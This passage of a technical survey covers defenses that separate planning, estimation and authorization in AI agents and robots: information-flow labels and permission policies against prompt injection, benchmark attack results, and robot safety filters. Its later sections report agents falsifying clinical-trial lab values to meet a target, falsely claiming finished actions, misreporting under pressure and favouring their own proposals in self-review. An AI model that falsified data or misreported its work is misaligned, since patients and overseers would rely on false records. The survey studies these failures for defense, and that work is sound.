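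### Labels for origin and readership

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that relaxes this restriction. It gives each piece of data two labels. One states whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent derives a new value z from x and y, the system computes z's labels:

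- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), which means that only people who may read both x and y may read z.

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Two basic rules use these labels to decide whether a tool call may run. The first allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers. An injected command can still trigger a message under the second rule, but the message can't reveal data to anyone who wasn't already allowed to see it.

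An LLM's output may depend on anything in its prompt, so FIDES labels every output according to the whole prompt. Once the planner has read one untrusted email, all its later decisions count as untrusted and the first rule blocks consequential actions. To avoid this, FIDES keeps untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass to tools without seeing the contents. The planner can open a variable, but doing so reduces its permissions.

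Sometimes the planner needs only one fact about the hidden text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar. The reading model can return only "yes" or "no" to the planner. It then puts the date and participants into a variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool. A stranger could still cause a false "yes" and a bogus meeting, but a yes-or-no answer cannot carry a new command. The policy's author has to decide whether that risk is acceptable for calendar entries. Costa and colleagues did not include these restricted answers in their benchmark tests.

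### Progent: permissions that shrink by default

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls tool calls without tracking where data came from. Its policies deny tool calls by default and consist of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "send Slack messages only to Alice". An LLM writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the LLM proposes three more permissions. After the agent looks up the account name, the LLM proposes limiting Slack messages to that account. One of the recent emails contains an injected command that might lead the LLM to propose permission to send email.

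An SMT solver, a separate logic program, determines whether a new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If it would, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. In the example, the Slack limit needs no approval, but the three additional permissions and the permission to send email do.

Progent fits existing agents more easily than CaMeL or FIDES, because it sits between the agent and its tools and doesn't require labels on data. But it cannot stop an attack that uses only calls the task needs. If the agent may post any text to Slack, for example, an injected command could change what it posts. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that untrusted tool results can influence updates to the policy and loosen it. The approval step prevents this only if the approver rejects the update.

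### What the proofs cover

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if two sets of files differ only in their confidential contents, any given sequence of tool calls that the policy allows will have the same publicly visible effects with either set. The agent's choice of sequence can still reveal confidential information. If the agent emails Dana only when a confidential file mentions a merger, an outsider who sees the email go out learns about the merger, even if the text is harmless. Preventing this would mean banning almost all outward actions after the agent has read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

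Progent's proof shows that the set of allowed calls never grows between approvals, but not that the first policy was right or that the later ones should have been approved.

These guarantees hold no matter how the LLM behaves, but they assume that the policies and, for FIDES, the labels are correct, and that the user and the tools are trustworthy. It takes measurement to find out how often attacks succeed in practice and how much useful work the agent still does.

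### What AgentDojo measures

The AgentDojo benchmark simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and online banking. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal in the same setting produced 629 attack cases. Ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The benchmark does not use an LLM judge, because an injected command could mislead the judge as well.

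Attack success depends heavily on the wording of the attack. Against GPT-4o in 2024, one general-purpose injection worked in 47.7 percent of cases when it correctly named the user and the model, but in only 23.2 percent when it named the wrong user. A low success rate may therefore mean that the attack was poor.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried a simple separation in which GPT-4o chose the tools for a task before it read any data, then lost access to all other tools. With this filter, attacks succeeded 7.5 percent of the time. However, in 17 percent of cases, the tools the task needed were also enough to carry out the attack.

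Later work offers several comparisons. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a filter against injected text, with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. *CT0* (2026) tested guard models in a small set of 32 tasks and 64 attack cases. The table gives results without and with each defense:

| Defense | Model and year | Tasks completed when not under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | GPT-4o, 2025 | 84% → 50% | 152 → 0 |
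| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-4o, 2025 | About the same | 39.9% → 1.0% |
| PIGuard (*AutoDojo*) | DeepSeek-v4-Pro, 2026 | 89.5% → 54.4% | Under 10% → 0% |
| First guard (*CT0*) | CT0, 2026 | 23 of 32 → 13 of 32 | 16 of 64 → 4 of 64 |
| Second guard (*CT0*) | CT0, 2026 | 23 of 32 → 22 of 32 | 16 of 64 → 2 of 64 |

The task figures for FIDES are simple averages over the four settings. Costa and colleagues report that a basic agent with the same policy checks completed only 42 percent of tasks, and FIDES completed 8 percentage points more. FIDES completed 34 points fewer than an unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points.

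The zero for FIDES comes from its developers' own inspection of three attacks that the benchmark counted as successful. They judged each one to be blocked, permitted by the policy or limited to changing text. They also labeled as untrusted every data field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. A company would have to work out which fields an attacker could reach, and a wrong label could let an attack through.

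Progent's 1.0 percent attack success rate comes from a test that automatically approved every proposed expansion of the policy, to simulate a careless user. In that setting the proof did not limit the policy, so the result mainly shows how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The first policy without updates reduced attack success to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have few to check.

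A newer model can resist standard attacks fairly well without any defense, as DeepSeek-v4-Pro did. The PIGuard filter stopped all the standard attacks, but when *AutoDojo* adapted its attacks to the filter, they succeeded in 8.2 percent of cases. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks got past a combination of two training-based defenses every time.

In October 2026, *Only What You've Signed up For* reported that no adaptive attacks succeeded against its system, CoDA, in any of the four settings. The experimenters gave CoDA the correct policy for each task, so the result shows how well CoDA enforces a good policy but not whether it would have one in practice.

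### The costs of separation

These restrictions most directly interfere with tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues put 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in this group, including almost half of the banking and Slack tasks. For example, a user may ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A rule that blocks injected commands will also block this request, because in both cases the agent takes its next action from text that someone else may have written. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that deliberately includes helpful instructions from third parties.

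An agent can complete these tasks by asking the user for approval. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the labels and rules so that it can avoid unnecessary violations. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a whole document as trusted, which replaces ten approvals with one for an email that lists ten tasks. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, it completed 59.1 percent of tasks without asking the user, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES. With o4-mini, it reduced approvals across all completed tasks from 36.8 to 19.2, but the completion rate fell from 75.7 to 73.2 percent.

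These runs contained no attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would refuse any harmful request. That assumption matters more when one endorsement covers a whole document, because a user who endorses an email without noticing an injected command makes that command trusted too.

They did measure attacks on a second benchmark, WASP, in which an agent uses simulated versions of the websites GitLab and Reddit. Injected text diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. The tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent didn't need to read what other users had written. Protection hardly hinders an agent in such tasks. PRUDENTIA never had to ask for approval and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent.

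Writing policies also takes work, and vague requests make it harder. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *AutoDojo*'s attacks on an undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded in 13.9 percent of cases when the request was fully specified and 66.7 percent when it left the choice of action to the agent. A vague request also gives an authorizer less basis for deciding which calls are necessary.

Hiding untrusted data can also leave the planner with too little evidence. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines because they were untrusted. GPT-4o judged a transaction suspicious from its amount alone and changed the password without opening the subject line. This counted as a success on the benchmark and broke no rule, but a large legitimate payment might have led to the same action.

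False data can do harm without causing any forbidden call. In the email example, the injected text might make the reading model write an empty or misleading summary, which the interpreter would then send to Dana as planned. A hotel's listing could also lead the agent to recommend that hotel regardless of its quality. The authorizer would allow both actions, because the user requested them and the error is in the agent's beliefs. A stricter policy could require every argument of a tool call to come from a trusted source, but then the agent couldn't pay a bill whose amount appears only on the bill.

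## Authorizing actions by physical safety checks

A safety check needs an estimate of the robot's position and speed, and a model of how the robot moves, because a list of permitted actions can't be used to determine whether a moving robot can still stop in time. For example, the command "move forward" may be harmless three meters from a staircase but disastrous one meter from it.

Refusing an action is also harder in a physical system. Blocking an email leaves things as they were, but a robot that receives no new command may keep rolling. The authorizer therefore has to replace a rejected action with a safe one, and engineers call such an authorizer a safety filter. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most filters are all-or-nothing. They leave the planner's action alone while a safety margin stays above a set minimum, and otherwise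 replace or alter it.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, pairs two controllers. A capable but unverified controller, such as a learned driving model, normally runs the system. A simple controller that engineers have verified takes over when the system is about to leave the recovery region, which is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep it safe. The safety guarantee depends on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, so engineers don't have to verify the capable one. Some production cars pair a learned driving system with a conventional one on a similar principle.

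At each check, the monitor applies this rule:

- If every state that the system could reach before the next check is inside the recovery region, the capable controller stays in charge.
- Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose a robot is heading for a staircase at 2 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 2 m/s every second. It needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 meter to stop. At 0.9 meters from the edge, it is still on the floor but can no longer stop in time, so the switch to braking has to happen while the robot is at least 1 meter away.

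Even a switch at exactly 1 meter may come too late. If the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the capable controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check. The robot would then have covered 0.21 meters and be moving at 2.2 m/s, so it would need another 1.21 meters to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch whenever less than 1.42 meters remain.

It also has to detect the danger early enough. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector based on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b are constants that depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This limits how fast the car can safely go. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 meters, the detector would be guaranteed to find a 0.6-meter obstacle only within 40 meters. A car that brakes at 4 m/s²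 could then go no faster than about 18 m/s and still stop in time, even if it reacted instantly. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away.

### Limiting each command

Simplex hands over control completely. A control barrier function instead limits each command, and the limit tightens as the system gets closer to danger. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the state x that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter allows an action a only if

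ḣ(x, a) + αh(x) ≥ 0,

where ḣ(x, a) is the rate at which h would change under that action and α is a positive constant. This lets h fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. A system that starts safe stays safe, provided that the model of its motion is right and at least one allowed action always exists.

For the robot near the staircase, let d be the remaining distance, v the speed and b the strongest braking. A suitable h is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

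h = d − v²/(2b).

The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so ḣ = −v − va/b. Putting this into the inequality gives the highest acceleration that the filter allows:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With v = 2 m/s, b = 2 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the stairs | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 (no speeding up) |
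| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² (half braking) |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

If the planner proposes to accelerate when the robot is at 2 meters, the filter makes the robot brake at 1 m/s², because that is the allowed action closest to the proposal. For a robot with several joints, finding the closest allowed action is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve at every step.

A safety filter that makes the smallest possible change to an action now may have to make larger changes later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned prediction of how much the filter will have to intervene in the future. In 100 collision-avoidance cases, this roughly halved the average size of the interventions. The original barrier condition still applies, so a bad prediction can make the filter less efficient but not less safe.

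Shielding is the counterpart for systems with a limited number of states and actions. Suppose the robot moves on a grid. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one square per step, and then it moves at the new speed. From speed v, a robot that slows at every step covers v(v − 1)/2 more squares before it stops, so it can stop safely only if at least that many squares ahead are free.

If the robot is moving at speed 3 with four free squares ahead, keeping that speed would leave one free square, but it would need three to stop. Speeding up to 4 would leave none, and it would need six. Slowing to 2 would leave two, and it would need only one. The shield therefore blocks the first two options, and the learned policy has to slow down. If people or other robots can move too, an action has to remain safe whatever they do next. A shield can also run during training, so that the policy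 learns with the restrictions in place.

### Following another car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, applies the same reasoning to a car that follows another. It gives the smallest gap that avoids a collision if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, might accelerate at a rate of up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car ahead brakes at a rate of no more than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

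Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind covers 10.25 meters and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 meters to stop, while the car ahead needs 25 meters. The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 meters.

The minimum distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the car behind could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum would be 12.8 meters. If its braking stayed at 4 m/s² but its response time were one second, the minimum would be 56.5 meters.

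### Best guesses and worst cases

Suppose the car measures a gap of 42 meters, which is 1.6 meters more than it needs on its best estimates. The car ahead may be moving 1 m/s slower than measured. At 19 m/s, that car would stop in 22.6 meters instead of 25, which raises the minimum gap to 42.8 meters. If the measured gap may also be wrong by 2 meters, the car needs a reading of at least 44.8 meters to be sure the gap is large enough, so a reading of 42 meters fails the worst-case check.

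A planner can reasonably work with averages and decide not to brake because the gap to the car ahead is probably long enough, and braking would waste time and might disturb the traffic behind. An authorizer has to ensure that the gap is long enough in every case within the stated error bounds. If it relied on the best estimate, a car that kept exactly the minimum measured gap would be too close about half the time, assuming symmetric errors.

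The optimizer's curse makes the best guess even less suitable for authorizing actions. A car choosing among several gaps to merge into tends to pick one it has overestimated, so the proposals that reach the authorizer are more likely than average to rest on overly favorable estimates.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applies this worst-case approach to robot arms working near people. Its filter uses limits on measurement error, sensor delay and human speed to compute everywhere a person could be during the robot's next movement and the stop that would follow it. The robot makes the movement only if its path stays clear of that area or, in tasks that involve touching, if any contact would be gentle enough.

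By contrast, *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) handles uncertainty about aircraft positions and speeds by voting. The method makes five slightly altered copies of the estimated state, a learned policy chooses an action for each, and the aircraft takes the most common one. If three copies lead to "keep speed" and two to "slow down", the aircraft keeps its speed, even if the two copies reveal a possible conflict. Voting is a sensible way to make a planner less sensitive to noise, but an authorizer would have to consider the possible conflict in those two copies.

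Worst-case checks need an estimator that supplies error bounds as well as a best guess. Many sensors have no hard limit on their error, so engineers have to choose a bound that holds nearly all the time. If the car checks its gap ten times a second and the bound holds 99.9 percent of the time, the error will exceed the bound in 36 checks an hour on average.

Outdated estimates can also break the bounds. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested barrier filters on a simulated robot arm. One filter received an obstacle's exact position at the start of each run and never updated it. In one group of tasks with moving obstacles, collisions occurred in 90.5 percent of runs with this filter and 90.0 percent without a filter. A filter that tracked the objects with a camera at every step reduced the rate to 30.5 percent.

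Tracking also introduces errors. In one group of long tasks where the obstacle stayed still, the robot had collisions in 39.5 percent of runs with the camera-based filter and 14.0 percent with the filter that was given the exact position. Some collisions in both cases may have happened because the barrier condition covered only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit things.

### What filters do to learned policies

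A filter can prevent collisions and still leave the robot unable to do its job. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a barrier filter on two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A real robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. Every run without the filter included a collision, and no run with it did. The table shows how often the arm finished the task, whether or not it hit anything, in 20 runs of each kind:

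| Model and task | No filter, usual training | Filter, usual training | Filter, varied paths in training | Filter, obstacle avoidance in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the filter pushing the arm away from the paths in its training demonstrations, after which π0.5 almost never finished the task. Replacing some demonstrations with more varied ones solved much of the problem without increasing their number. The filter was still necessary. Without it, π0.5 trained on varied paths avoided collisions in only 80 percent of sponge runs, and in 50 percent when the obstacles were unfamiliar. Engineers can add a filter without changing the planner, but the planner may need training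 that prepares it for the filter's corrections.

Römer and colleagues avoid most of this problem by slowing or stopping the arm on its planned path instead of pushing it off that path. When the arm sorted blocks beside a person, it succeeded in 80 percent of runs with this braking filter, compared with 43 percent with a barrier filter. Across four combinations of task and policy, the arm succeeded 80 percent of the time with the braking filter and 79 percent without it. It never broke the safety limits with the filter, but was outside them 56 percent of the time without it. Braking works well when a person will soon move away, but it would not have helped in Huang and colleagues' tests, where the obstacle stayed on the path and the arm had to go round it.

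For driving, *AutoAgent0* (2026) tested a series of additions to a learned driving model in simulated traffic, with many rare and difficult situations. The first addition was a set of rules that rejects trajectories with a poor score for collision risk, road limits and progress. The others improved the information about the scene and let the car try maneuvers such as reversing or passing an obstacle:

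| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route | Recovery triggers per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 | None |
| With rule checks | 60.0% | 0.095 | Not reported |
| With better scene information as well | 74.0% | 0.050 | 54.2 |
| With recovery maneuvers as well | 83.4% | 0.145 | 20.3 |

The rule checks prevented almost four in five collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because the car had only a cautious fallback when they rejected its plan. Finding missed pedestrians and removing false detections improved both figures, so poor estimation caused much of the apparent drop in success. The recovery maneuvers got more cars to their destinations but nearly tripled collisions from their lowest level.

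*AutoAgent0* also tested RSS as a monitor on 160 routes. The average driving score rose from 66.7 to 69.5, but the success rate fell from 63.8 to 55.6 percent. The car braked only if the braking trajectory also scored higher than the original one. Because the scores could override the monitor, the test does not show how RSS would perform as an authorizer.

A safety filter can reduce violations without making a car less useful. *CoSafe* (2026) describes a filter that coordinates interventions across a traffic scene instead of protecting one car at a time. It reports that adding the filter to driving systems reduced safety violations by 87.8 percent, and that the cars completed 16 percent more of their routes on average.

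### When stopping is the wrong answer

Worst-case margins can bring a system to a halt. If every car left a 44.8-meter gap and other drivers kept moving into it, a car that restored the gap each time would keep falling back. An earlier version of Bansal and colleagues' system treated every obstacle in view as if it were in the car's lane, and could respond only by stopping completely.

Their new version uses lane boundaries from the learned driving model to ignore irrelevant obstacles. They prove that the car remains protected if only the learned obstacle detector fails, but the risk increases if lane detection fails too. Suppose each fault has a 50 percent chance of causing a crash when nothing stops it, and a lane fault has a 50 percent chance of misleading the safety layer. With both faults, the crash risk is 75 percent without a safety layer, 50 percent with the old version and 62.5 percent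 with the new one. The calculation treats the two faults' effects as independent, although both outputs come from the same learned model.

The new version can also send the planner the limit that a proposal breaks, so that the planner can submit another proposal before the safety layer takes over. This requires a planner that accepts such feedback. The end-to-end driving model in the main tests did not, so this feature was tested with a different planner.

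Stopping may not be safe. A car should not stop on a railroad crossing, and Guo and colleagues note that an airliner cannot stop before an intersection of flight routes. In these cases the simple controller has to do something more complicated than stop, which makes it harder to verify. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that driving filters mostly check for collisions and road limits, not whether the car can still complete its mission. A series of individually safe detours could leave the car without enough charge to reach its destination.

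### What standards require

Runtime assurance covers designs in which a trusted monitor limits an unverified component during operation. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes such a design for functions too complex to verify by conventional methods. Bansal and colleagues report that safety certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable machine learning output, so their use of learned lane boundaries would need an exception or a rule change. For driving, IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but leaves the values to developers.

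For robots that work near people, Römer and colleagues apply two of the four methods described in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to stop completely before anyone could touch it. Power and force limiting allows contact if the impact stays below the thresholds for pain and injury.

Römer and colleagues set the energy limit at 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 for a hand that the robot might trap, and 0.001 for an eye. For a moving robot part with an effective mass of 5 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02 m/s. The authorizer therefore needs data on which part of the body is nearby and whether it could get trapped, as well as how far away the person is.

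### Harms without a formula

All these checks require someone to express the harm as a quantity that the system can calculate. This is possible for falling down stairs or hitting a hand too hard, but nobody has an agreed way to calculate the harm of frightening a patient or leaving medicine where a child might find it.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explores learned filters that take their constraints in words. On two collision-avoidance tasks, filters working from images and text had intervention rates of 13 to 19 percent, but the robot still collided in 46 to 72 percent of runs. On a task whose steps had to be done in order, the intervention rates were 69 and 72 percent, and the robot completed the task at most 2 percent of the time. Such filters could eventually cover harms that engineers cannot write as equations. For now, they are unverified, so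 a Simplex design would need a verified monitor and fallback for them too.

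## What goes wrong when one component does two of the jobs

Permission gates and safety filters can keep an agent from doing some useful work, so the case for them depends on what goes wrong without them. These failures differ depending on which jobs a single component combines.

### Planning and authorization: a prohibition becomes a cost

A planner that also decides what is allowed has to account for prohibitions when it calculates which action to take. The obvious way is to assign a loss L to breaking a rule. If the planner estimates that an action is forbidden with probability p, the expected loss is pL, and the planner takes the action whenever the estimated gain exceeds pL.

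Suppose the delivery robot is unsure whether its clearance covers a fire door. It puts the probability that the door is forbidden at 0.6 and treats a violation as equivalent to 300 seconds of delay, so the expected penalty pL is 180 seconds. Going through the door would save 150 seconds, so if the robot estimates the saving correctly, it takes the detour. If it overestimates the saving at 200 seconds, it goes through the door and probably commits a violation, even though it has learned nothing new about its clearance. The optimizer's curse makes such errors more likely as the robot compares more doors.

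Raising L can instead make the robot avoid doors it is allowed to use. If L is 1,000 seconds, the robot stays away from the fire door unless it expects to save more than 600 seconds. But it also avoids an ordinary office door that would save 30 seconds if it estimates a 5 percent chance that the door is forbidden, because pL is then 50 seconds. If L is infinite, the robot refuses every action that has any chance of being forbidden. A separate authorizer avoids this trade-off because it ignores the estimated saving, so an overestimate can change which door the planner proposes but not whether the authorizer approves it.

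Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave LLM agents rules in a prompt and a performance target that conflicted with those rules. In one scenario, the agent recruited patients for a clinical trial. The rules allowed it to invite only patients who met the medical criteria, and the user wanted at least 50 eligible patients invited each day. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualified. The other 25 had a lab result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. An agent running the model Minimax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that these results might be data entry errors, and overwrote them with values between 5.1 and 7.5.

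Each of the 40 scenarios had two wordings. A panel of LLM judges found intentional violations in 0 to 62.8 percent of runs, depending on the model, and nine of the twelve models had rates of at least 25 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, so violations are not inevitable when the rules are only in the prompt. With only 40 scenarios, however, its true rate could be as high as about 9 percent.

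These results are consistent with models weighing rules against their goals, but they don't show that any model did this. Li and colleagues also didn't test a version with a separate authorizer, so the results don't show how much one would help overall. In the clinical trial scenario, the agent had permission to change patients' files. An authorizer that denied changes to lab results would have stopped the falsification regardless of the model's reasoning.

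Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). This is evidence about the model's behavior, but it does not show what a separate authorizer would have stopped.

In some systems, the planner reviews its own proposals before dispatch. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that LLMs judge an action to be safer and more correct when they treat it as their own than when the prompt presents it neutrally. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and weaker for actions from people or other models. Testing a model on prewritten actions may therefore overstate how well it would review its own.

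Suppose a planner proposes a harmful action for one request in 100, and an independent reviewer misses one in ten of these actions. One request in 1,000 then leads to harm. If the planner reviews itself, the misunderstanding that produced a harmful proposal may also lead it to approve that proposal. If that happens eight times in ten, one request in 125 leads to harm.

Self-review has some value. Li and colleagues found a substantial number of cases in which a model later judged its own run to be unethical, but by then the actions had taken effect. To prevent harm, the review would have to come before dispatch, and the surrounding program would have to treat a refusal as binding.

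### Estimation and planning: the goal distorts the belief

The Minimax agent's claim about data entry errors was also a false belief that happened to help it meet its target. A component that both estimates the state and pursues a goal can get closer to that goal by reporting something the evidence doesn't support.

Suppose the evidence gives a probability q that a task is complete, and the component reports a probability r. If the Brier score is its only penalty, its best report is r = q. Now suppose that it also receives a bonus of kr, because a confident report of success is more likely to earn a reward. On average, its score is

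kr − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r².

This is highest at r = q + k/2, capped at 1. If q is 0.5 and k is 0.4, the component does best by reporting 0.7. Training can create such a bonus if the grader accepts claims of success without checking them. Using a separate model as the estimator does not necessarily remove the bonus, because the estimator's training may still reward task success, as one of the four scores in *Agent-BRACE* does.

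A component that does both jobs can also create its own evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that gave a definite answer after their logs recorded failures such as "No results found!" In some cases, an agent wrote a synthetic report, then read and analyzed it as if it were a source. The paper suggests that general incentives to finish the task are responsible, but its ten illustrative case studies cannot establish the cause.

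An agent can also report an action as done when it only intended to do it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs from a simulated customer service benchmark. In 616 of them, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained none. In 753, the agent admitted it couldn't finish or handed the case over, and the other 361 were ambiguous.

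The share of failures that included a false claim ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks included a false claim, compared with only 3 percent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This fits the idea that an independent check reduces false claims, but only one of the three settings had such a check, and it may have differed in other ways.

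A second LLM that reads the transcript is a poor substitute for checking the database. The best LLM judge that Advani tested rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one only 64 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). A simple classifier trained on word patterns did so about 83 percent of the time. The LLM judges tended to take confident language as evidence of success.

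Advani also reports that, when each method flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, the classifier found 72 percent of false successes and the best judge only 13 percent. The comparison is unfair because, judging by the reported precision figures, false successes made up about 45 percent of the runs in the judge's sample but only about 7 percent in the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10 percent of its sample could find only about 22 percent of the false successes in it.

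False claims do not prove that a goal distorted the agent's belief, because the agent may have lost track of the task's state. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) required agents to report their current stage throughout a task and compared the reports with the actual state. Some agents named a stage that the task had already passed, and others reported finished tasks as unfinished. These errors understate progress, so a bias toward claiming success cannot explain them.

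To isolate the effect of goals and circumstances, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks with identical facts. One version of each pair was neutral. The other added an inducement to misreport, such as a threat of replacement for missing a deadline, or a review system that checked only whether attachments were present. An LLM judged whether the agent misrepresented facts it had been given. Averaged over nine recent models, the rates were:

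| Type of task | Neutral version | Version with an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 31.3% | 87.0% |

Even models that did well in the neutral version were affected. On the long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 1.5 to 47.8 percent, and Grok 4.5's from 3.1 to 99.6 percent. The judge's verdicts matched the human reviewers' combined verdicts in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

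The test measures what agents report and do, not what they internally represent, so an agent may have had an accurate belief and misreported it. An authorizer that relies on the report would be misled either way. Some inducements, such as an instruction to preserve an earlier conclusion without reopening the review, came close to asking for a false report, so obedience may explain part of the effect. More pressure did not always increase misreporting. When Xu and colleagues combined four inducements, Claude Opus 5's misreporting rate fell from 58.7 to 19.3 percent and its refusal rate rose from 24.2 to 57.0 percent.

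One remedy is for a separate program to keep the record of what the agent has done. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with simulated projects in which a user asked for steps out of order, canceled some and mentioned finished ones again. The program marked a step as done only when it found a valid receipt, whatever the agent claimed. They changed how this record affected the agent but kept the model and the projects the same. Qwen3-235B, without reasoning at each turn, completed the following shares of projects without a mistake:

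| How the record reached the agent | Projects without a mistake |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist in the prompt | 55% |
| An instruction each turn based on the record | 84% |
| The same instruction, with a gate that refused conflicting actions | 98% |

An accurate record was not enough on its own. In one run, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated it. An agent that kept its own unverified ledger did better than one given the accurate checklist, so taking the record away from the planner can hurt performance. The 98 percent score mainly reflects the gate, because a trivial program that attempted every request scored 99 percent behind it. The gate also depends on correct judgments. On another benchmark, where the agent had to recognize from free text when to act, enforcing the program's mistaken judgments made a smaller model do worse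 than with the transcript alone.

### Estimation and authorization: a convincing account becomes proof

When one component both estimates the facts and grants permission, a convincing story can be enough to obtain access. An attacker can put the story in a document, as in prompt injection, or a user can type it directly.

Suppose one in 1,000 requests to recover a locked account comes from an attacker. Attackers can copy what real owners write, so the wording doesn't help tell them apart, and the estimator gives each requester a 99.9 percent probability of being the owner. That estimate is calibrated, but a system that treats it as permission will let in every attacker. Once attackers learn that the method works, they will also send more requests, and the estimate will then be too high.

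Proof of authority has to include something a requester can't supply just by writing a convincing message, such as a code sent to the email address on file. A code sent to an address the requester has just provided shows only that the requester controls that address.

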